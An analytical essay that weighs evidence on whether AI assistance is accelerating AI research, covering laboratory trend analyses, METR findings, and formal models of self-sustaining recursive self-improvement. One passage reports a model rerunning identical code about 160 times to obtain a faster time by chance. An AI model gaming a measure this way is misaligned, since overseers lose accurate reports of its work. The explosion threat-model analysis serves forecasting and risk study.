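*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves the general question open because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve these methods. The answer probably differs between stages of training. METR expects improvements in post-training, or in running a finished model, to be fairly cheap to check. Testing a change to pre-training may require millions of dollars of compute, so agents can't try hundreds of variants and keep the best.

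### Research without a fixed score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that no automatic check can score. Agents built on Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, so a shortage of working code was clearly no longer the problem, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach.

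METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring, which the speedrun's organisers do for every contestant.

However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a case in which AI systems, working on their own, produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. How much this result shows about productivity depends on whether the experts had similar amounts of time and compute.

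Longer tasks are also harder for agents. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had risen by more than 20 percentage points since March. These estimates come from everyday work at a company whose models and resources changed over the same months, so they don't isolate the effect of better AI. But they cover more kinds of work than the speedrun does. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

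## Do the laboratories' own trends show a gain beyond added inputs?

Tests on fixed problems can't show whether a whole laboratory is progressing faster. Laboratories can compare their models over time and know how they built each one, and Anthropic regularly publishes its judgement on this question.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also crosses it by dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

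Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the doubling. If extra chips and staff made a laboratory 1.6 times as fast and AI multiplied that by 1.5, its pace would rise 2.4-fold, but it would not meet the criterion because AI's share was only 1.5-fold. Anthropic wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, and a larger budget can raise the pace without one.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic first checks whether capabilities are improving faster than before. If they are, it looks for the cause, and if not, it considers an AI-driven acceleration unlikely. This first check could miss a real effect, because the overall pace would stay the same if AI began to help in the same year that slower growth in chips offset the gain.

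### How Anthropic measures the slope

Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI, combines results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic takes the best score for each of its own models, leaves out models that did not beat the previous best, and fits two straight lines to the remaining scores over time. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by that of the earlier one.

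For Mythos Preview, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the start of the later line. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it estimated the earlier slope at about 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above that line. As a simplified case, suppose the later line runs from a model exactly on the old trend to Mythos Preview. Its slope is then 13.6 + 5.8/t, where t is the time between the two models in years, so the ratio is higher when the starting model is closer in time to Mythos Preview.

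| Start of the later line | Slope in points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before Mythos Preview | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 months before | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 months before | 48.4 | 3.6 |

One high score produces all three ratios, so they are poor estimates of how much faster progress has become. The score is also imprecise, because few benchmarks are hard enough to distinguish models at this level. When Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models, the trend still bent upwards, but by very different amounts.

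The slope ratio does not control for compute or data, because it compares scores only with release dates. At the slope of 6.5 used earlier, a training run 2.4 times as large as the trend predicts could raise the score by 5.8 points without any help from AI. This conversion is rough because the AECI and the public ECI use different benchmarks.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic looked for the cause of the bend by interviewing the people behind the gains it could identify, rather than by subtracting the effect of added inputs. It concluded that they had worked without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate publicly because the advances are commercially sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI had helped them,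 so researchers who report little help may well be right, although they may also understate it because they want the credit.

Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it mostly checked claims of success, so it may have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

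Timing is another reason for caution, because any AI help in building Mythos Preview came mostly from earlier, weaker models. The model's own effect on the pace of research would appear only in its successors.

Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require an uplift about ten times the roughly fourfold one its staff reported, or about fortyfold. If the pace of progress is proportional to uplift raised to a constant power ε, then 40^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

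Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a factor of 2.1 for the same uplift, just above the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on an elasticity it has not published. But with Kwa's lower estimate of the uplift, 2.5, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast even at Greenblatt's exponent.

Anthropic relied mainly on everyday experience to judge whether Mythos Preview could replace researchers. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would lower these numbers. It also published examples of the model's poor judgement. In one, the model optimised a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a faster time by chance.

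Outside testers saw more progress. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Mythos Preview still judged the quality of its ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and the task was unusually easy to check.

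Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### Did later models stay above the trend?

A lasting acceleration should move the best models further and further above the old trend, while a single advance should lift them by a roughly constant amount. Later releases do not yet show which happened. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend, but neither was Anthropic's most capable model, so they are weak evidence of how the best models are progressing.

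In the system card for Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports an AECI score of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which is statistically indistinguishable, and both scores were above the old trend. Anthropic sees no further change in slope but does not consider the evidence conclusive. The interval for Opus 5 covers about eight months of progress at the old rate, so a few releases close together can hardly show whether the slope has changed again.

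Anthropic also keeps internal measures that combine estimates of productivity with data on AI use and output. By these measures, AI speeds up the company's work meaningfully, especially on well-defined tasks, but falls short of a sustained doubling. Most of the help is in engineering, with less in research judgement, and the speedup did not jump when Opus 5 arrived. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 again reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and the company did not consider the model close to replacing its researchers.

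In its October 2026 assessment, METR gives AI more credit and attributes to it most of the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's scores since October 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold. If AI caused two thirds of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress 1.6 times as fast.

METR's finding is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's view in April that the bend came from human research, although METR's period also includes models built after Mythos Preview, so AI's role may have grown. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is the best input control on a laboratory trend so far, but it does not cover experiments, staff or training tasks.

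Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's other evidence. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and anyone can apply the slope method to public benchmark scores. But outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's figures without its internal benchmarks, or judge what caused the improvements without records of how Anthropic made each one.

### When Claude "leads" the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the work Claude leads as completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index may reflect those models' errors in judging what counts as leading.

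The share of work that Claude leads has risen strikingly, but it does not measure the rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 equally large tasks a month and Claude leads one of them. Claude's share could rise from 1% to 26% in two ways.

| | At first | Claude replaces people | Claude adds to their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks led by people | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| Tasks led by Claude | 1 | 26 | 35 |
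| Total | 100 | 100 | 134 |
| Claude's share | 1% | 26% | 26% |

If Claude takes over tasks and the people who used to do them produce nothing extra, the laboratory gets no more done. If people lead as many tasks as before and Claude adds its own, output rises by about a third, provided the new tasks are as valuable as the old ones. Progress might rise by less, because the extra tasks compete for the same experiment compute. On the other hand, the index leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead.

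Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, published in June, is closer to a test of judgement, but Mythos Preview's 64% success rate against human researchers does not show how much better its decisions were, because choosing a slightly more efficient test counts as a win just as avoiding a month of wasted experiments does. The model's choices could also speed up research only if a laboratory acted on them. In July Anthropic still found that AI helped mostly with engineering, so the model's advantage on individual decisions had apparently not yet much changed how the company directs its research.

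### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities.

The claim is about what the system can do, and OpenAI judged it by its own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a news report by Help Net Security (2026), notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such an agent can still save a researcher a lot of time if she only needs to answer an occasional question, but it saves much less if she has to read through hours of work to find an error.

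*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though the researchers may need hours or days.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that the trend on OpenAI's real research tasks is flat. If so, higher benchmark scores have not carried over to the work that matters most for a feedback loop. But in OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded on their own at many more long tasks than in March. Both can be right if they cover different tasks. Researchers may also have learned which tasks to give to agents, which would raise success rates in everyday work even if the agents did not improve.

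### The public trend beside the inputs

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. That rate is higher than before 2024 but has been fairly steady since then. The faster trend started before coding agents could have contributed much. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was released only in February 2025.

The inputs grew quickly over the same period. Most of the figures below are estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, but the one for compute spending comes from Epoch AI.

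| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Best ECI score | 14 to 16 points a year since 2024 |
| Training compute | 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 |
| Stock of AI chips | About 3.3-fold a year |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2- to 3-fold a year, 2023–2025 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | About 3-fold from 2025 to 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

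At the same slope of 6.5, growth in training compute of 4- to 5-fold a year should raise the ECI by 9.0 to 10.5 points. That leaves 3.5 to 7 points of the yearly rise, equivalent to a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 1.7- to 2.9-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of roughly threefold a year for pre-training between 2012 and 2023, before AI gave much help. On these figures, the public trend shows no gain beyond the earlier rate.

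Training compute may have grown much more slowly recently, as Ho suggested in February 2026, which would change the answer. If it had not grown at all, a 15-point rise would correspond to a tenfold gain in efficiency. Even then, better data and more research effort might explain the gain. Without reliable figures for recent training runs, we can't tell from the ECI trend whether AI assistance has helped.

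### What a steady trend can hide

Research can become less productive even while progress stays steady. If research effort triples every year and progress stays the same, each unit of effort achieves a third as much as the year before. Cunningham and colleagues assume roughly this for AI, basing their estimate of threefold yearly growth in effort on staff and chips. They leave out AI labour, which they think was still a small share of spending. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress also needs more and more research.

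AI assistance could be helping a great deal without changing the trend. The example below counts only the points left after subtracting training compute.

| | Year one | Later year without AI help | Later year with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort from people and experiments | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Increase in effort from AI | None | None | 1.5-fold |
| Effort needed for each point | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
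| Points gained | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the middle column, more people and experiments exactly make up for harder problems. In the last column, problems have become harder still, and the laboratory would have gained only 4 points without AI. An outsider sees a 6-point gain in every case. To tell the two later years apart, the outsider would need to know how quickly problems are getting harder, which nobody can observe directly. Extrapolating from the years before AI assistance assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the old rate.

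This weakens Anthropic's assumption that an unchanged overall pace rules out an AI-driven acceleration. But a steady trend isn't evidence of a hidden gain. It would be something of a coincidence if AI contributed exactly enough to offset harder problems, and the simpler explanation is that AI has not yet changed the pace much.

Even a hundredfold rise in AI labour need not have a large effect. Suppose it goes from 0.05% of a laboratory's research spending to 5%, while other spending stays the same. If a dollar of AI labour is worth about as much as a dollar spent on salaries or experiments, research effort rises by only about 5%. It would rise by more if agents were worth much more than they cost, but the growth rate alone doesn't show whether they are.

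### Is an acceleration beginning?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others, argues more cautiously that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for explosive acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

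The main evidence for this is the speed of change inside the companies, especially the growing share of work that Claude leads and the improving quality of its research decisions. The same paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's assessment is the only evidence here that links AI to faster progress in the resulting models.

Forecasts are more divided. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. The questions differ, since such a system might exist without tripling the rate of progress, and the METR forecasts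 predate most of the evidence above.

Several results count against an acceleration. The ECI has risen at a steady rate while laboratories have used far more AI, chips and staff. Anthropic, which has the most detailed information about its own research, has repeatedly found less than a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that the research gain from each improvement in AI is still too small for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they think the gain is increasing.

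Much of the apparent disagreement is about timing. AI that mostly speeds up engineering could rapidly increase automation but only modestly increase the pace of progress, as long as experiments and human judgement limit the rest of the work. Most of the evidence through September fits this pattern. METR's October finding is the main reason to think the effect on progress may already be larger. Anthropic could make that finding testable by releasing the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, together with its figures for experiment compute and staff.

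## Would the gains sustain themselves if compute and data stopped growing?

The laboratories' trends come from years in which every input grew, so they can't show what AI assistance alone would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues use a model to work out when AI systems could keep accelerating AI progress while human labour, compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

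This standard is demanding because progress has to keep getting faster. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee that, since progress in the model still slows if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

### When does progress speed itself up?

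The growth of algorithmic efficiency A follows the formula from the forecast of a compute slowdown, with total research effort R, including AI labour, in place of experiment compute:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ/A^β

As before, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Ideas are now slightly harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%. But the same gain raises the capability of the next model by v%, and each 1% of capability raises research effort by u%. Effort therefore rises by u × v%, which raises the growth rate by λ × u × v%. Progress speeds up if this is more than β%. Dividing by β gives the condition:

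r × u × v > 1, where r = λ/β

The returns to research effort, r, are easiest to measure when progress has been steady, because they then equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The three quantities can change over time, so the condition may hold one year and fail the next.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues calculate r using the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and experiment compute have also each grown about threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. For v, they use the slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, assuming that better algorithms raise capability just as more compute does.

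The condition then becomes 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u must exceed about 0.15. This means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

A threefold gain in efficiency is worth 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points. Laboratories tripled their research effort each year to achieve it, or about 15% more effort for each point. Progress can accelerate by itself only above the threshold, where each point increases research effort by more than the next point requires.

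There is almost no direct evidence on u, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, u is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. The product r × u × v is then 0.56, so the condition fails.

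AI's help can still have value if the condition isn't met. The table shows how long a laboratory would take to improve its efficiency after all outside inputs stopped growing, if λ and β are both 1 and efficiency had been tripling every year until then.

| r × u × v | 3-fold gain | 9-fold gain | 27-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (better models add no research effort) | 1.8 years | 7.3 years | 24 years |
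| 0.56 | 1.3 years | 3.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

At 0.56, progress slows, but a ninefold gain still takes less than half the time it would if better models added nothing.

### How easily the answer changes

In the next table, only the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The others are new arithmetic with their formula.

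| Assumption changed | Extra effort needed per point | Extra effort gained per point | r × u × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| The uplift applies only to labour, a third of research cost | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Both of these changes | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year and the uplift is 2.5-fold, not 4-fold | 7% | 6% | 0.78 |

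Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold growth as its best guess, which would raise r to ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. But growth that fast fits the recent ECI trend only if frontier training compute has hardly grown. The calculation also assumes that research effort still triples each year, but effort may be growing faster with the recent surge in AI labour. If it were growing fivefold each year, r would be 1.4 and the threshold 11%, so a gain of 9% would again fall below it.

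The correction for labour is harder to avoid. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gains, but research also requires experiments. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises less than people's productivity, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If a firm's spending shares equal its elasticities, a 9% gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only 3%. This correction outweighs even the optimistic estimate of efficiency growth, so the condition was probably not met on average over those 16 points.

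The recent rate of gain could be higher than the average, though. Suppose the uplift rose to 1.5-fold over the first ten points and then to fourfold over the last six. The recent gain would be ln(4/1.5)/6, or 16% per point, which is above the original threshold before the correction for labour. Cunningham and colleagues think u is probably rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

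They also suggest estimating u from spending. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one extra ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives u. Even at 30%, u would reach 0.15 only if AI labour made up about half of all research spending. If its share were 5%, an extra point would add at most 1.5% to research effort.

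That is far below 9%. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps, or laboratories may have been spending too little on AI labour. In the second case, AI labour's share of spending understates its value. The hundredfold increase at OpenAI suggests that laboratories had good reason to buy more. The 15% to 30% figure is also weak because it combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations.

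A laboratory could test the condition more directly by comparing its research output when using each of two of its own models. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. A one-point difference is too small to measure reliably. For models five points apart, the newer one would have to raise research effort about 2.2-fold, which should be much easier to detect.

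Cunningham and colleagues describe all of this as a very rough calibration and warn that the model itself may be wrong. The model treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, but the benefit of some algorithmic improvements depends on how much compute is used. If compute stopped growing, v might fall because some new methods would have too little compute to work well. v could also fall if data stopped growing and better algorithms had too little good data to learn from.

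### Are the returns to research above one?

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of papers in each. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies wholly above one.

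Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency across the field grew about threefold. They gave compute a weight of two thirds and labour one third. On a logarithmic scale, research effort then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Efficiency grew by 1.1 a year, and dividing that by 1.15 gives an r just under one.

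This is the return when labour and compute expand together. If AI expands labour while compute stays fixed, only labour's one-third weight applies, and the return falls to about 0.3. The same adjustment lowers the estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6. The adjustment assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and compute, which is the middle position in the dispute over whether labour can make up for limited compute.

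Measuring only OpenAI's own inputs leaves out the academic research it benefits from. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Paper counts, by contrast, don't directly measure the compute behind the results.

### From full automation to a tenfold pace

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate what the estimates from paper counts would imply once AI does all the research. They ignore limits on compute and data, and assume that the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency. Under these assumptions, u × v equals one, so progress accelerates whenever r is above one.

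The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Efficiency must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times, for the growth rate to rise tenfold.

Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling and round up to nine doublings:

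4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The result is sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows. Only the table's first row comes from the paper.

| Assumption changed | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| Efficiency initially triples each year, so the first doubling takes 7.6 months | 29 months |
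| λ and β are both half as large, so r is the same | 32 months |
| Compute stays fixed and labour has a weight of one third | Never, because each doubling takes longer than the last |

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because duplicated work should keep λ below one. Two estimates with the same r can imply very different speeds.

Chan and colleagues give reasons the true r could be lower or higher than estimated. It could be lower because compute grew fast in the years the estimates cover, which made some software improvements possible and increased the measured effect of others. It could be higher because most estimates leave out gains from post-training and from better software tools around a model. A smarter AI researcher may also be worth more than many mediocre ones, and researchers may find ways to learn more from small experiments.

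Another difficulty is that the existing estimates measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much compute each one uses. If AI finds ways to run models with less compute, the same chips can run more AI researchers, which may then find further savings. Cunningham and colleagues show in an appendix that this additional feedback loop could cause self-sustaining acceleration even when r × u × v is below one. They think the loop is currently weak, because agents in the NanoGPT speedrun soon gained little from extra spending.

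### A large speed-up that fades

If r is below one, full automation can still cause a burst of progress because the laboratory suddenly gains a large AI workforce. The pace then declines because AI researchers improve too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year, automation immediately makes progress five times as fast, and compute and staff stay constant from then on. The table shows the laboratory's progress each year, measured in years of progress at the old pace, assuming that β is 1 and AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency.

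| Year | No automation | Automation, r = 0.5 | Automation, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With r at 0.8, the laboratory makes about 6.6 years of progress in three years, although the acceleration never sustains itself. A compute bottleneck might not prevent such a burst, because the maximum speed-up from extra labour may be well above fivefold.

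In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They count progress from both growing compute and better software, so three of their years represent more progress than three years in the table. These probabilities are judgements based on uncertain values for the initial jump, r and the limits of software.

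An r above one can't last forever either, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how far it can improve before then.

### Time between rounds of research

With an r of 1.2, the formula behind the last table gives infinite efficiency within 11 months. No laboratory could achieve that, because each round of improvement takes time.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on this delay. He calls the time between one model and the better model it helps to build the "generation time". He shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

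For example, suppose every generation takes six months, and efficiency rises twofold in the first, fourfold in the second, eightfold in the third, and so on. After three years, efficiency is about two million times its starting level. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into the first year, and efficiency becomes infinite by the end of it. Ord argues that researchers have neglected the first kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but always finite.

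The delay is a problem for the 17-month calculation because a single training run can take three months or more, while the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth half a month. Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively faster. But this doesn't shorten the loop if a laboratory uses the savings to train a stronger model instead of finishing sooner.

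*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the delay as separate from the gain from better AI and the rising difficulty of research. The distinction is useful because a feedback loop could be strong enough to accelerate progress, but the acceleration could still take years to appear.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord argued that AI improving itself would probably not cause an explosion, though he did not rule one out.

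### Faster progress only where answers are easy to check

The feedback loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider the possibility that progress accelerates only in these capabilities and in other easily checked work, such as programming and much of mathematics.

Faster growth in efficiency accelerates broad capabilities only if each gain in efficiency keeps adding enough to them. Suppose efficiency used to triple each year and now grows ninefold, which is twice the growth rate on a natural logarithmic scale. If each unit on that scale used to add 6.5 points to a score for broad ability but now adds only 3, the yearly gain falls slightly, from 7.1 points to 6.6. Most users would see no faster improvement, even though research on algorithms had accelerated.

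A halt in data growth could make progress narrower, because checkable tasks can replace missing data more easily in programming than in science or business. However, narrow progress could later spread. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how to learn from far fewer examples, which might help it in the areas where data is scarce.

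The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, but expects losses at each stage to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that agents can optimise a single measure, while the best researchers combine many improvements without making the model worse at something else. He compares this to automated searches for better model designs and settings, which caused excitement during his doctorate (2017 to 2022) but never changed his job.

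He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Agents built on similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and human managers still decide which projects get expensive compute.

In the model's terms, Lambert expects u to fall as the easier uses of AI run out. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate any of the quantities in the condition, and some of the losses depend on people continuing to supervise the agents. His forecast of linear progress is also hard to test because he doesn't state a scale. The ECI has been rising roughly linearly, but at the slope above, a steady 15 points a year corresponds to about ten times as much effective compute every year.

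### When revenue buys more compute and data

So far, outside inputs have stayed fixed. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, analyse how the research loop combines with the economic one, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues apply their method to AI companies and find that progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough, provided that their combined strength exceeds one:

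r × u × v + y × (v + d) + r × v × y × s > 1

Here y is the percentage rise in a company's revenue or budget from a 1% rise in capability, d is how strongly capability responds to data, and s is the share of research spending that goes to compute. The first term is the research loop discussed above. The term with v + d covers larger training runs and more training data, and the last term covers more experiments and AI labour.

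A rough calculation, found in neither paper, suggests how much investment could matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year. With the ECI rising by 15 points a year, revenue grows about 7% per point (ln 3/15). Suppose s is two thirds, data adds nothing, and the research loop has the lower value of 0.19 from the sensitivity table.

| Share of revenue growth caused by better models | Research loop | Larger training runs | More experiments and AI labour | Total |
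|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Half | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The total in the first row is close to one partly because it uses growth rates from a period of steady progress. The more informative result is that investment contributes much more than the research loop. That result depends on how much revenue growth comes from better models. Some comes from new customers for existing models, and budgets also depend on investors' expectations.

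Investment can't keep growing this fast for long unless the wider economy grows with it. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI's yearly spending on compute from about $50 billion to $1.35 trillion. AI has had little measurable effect on the economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Construction may become a limit sooner. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects after local opposition.

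AI could also help design better chips, which would increase compute without a larger budget. Chan and colleagues describe a finding by Davidson and his coauthors that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But factories have to make the new chips, so this loop takes years instead of months.

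If purchases of compute and data stopped growing, the two investment terms would disappear, leaving only the research loop. Its estimated strength is 0.56 if the fourfold uplift applies to all research effort, and 0.19 if it applies only to labour. At either value, AI assistance would keep producing gains for a while, but each would take longer than the last.
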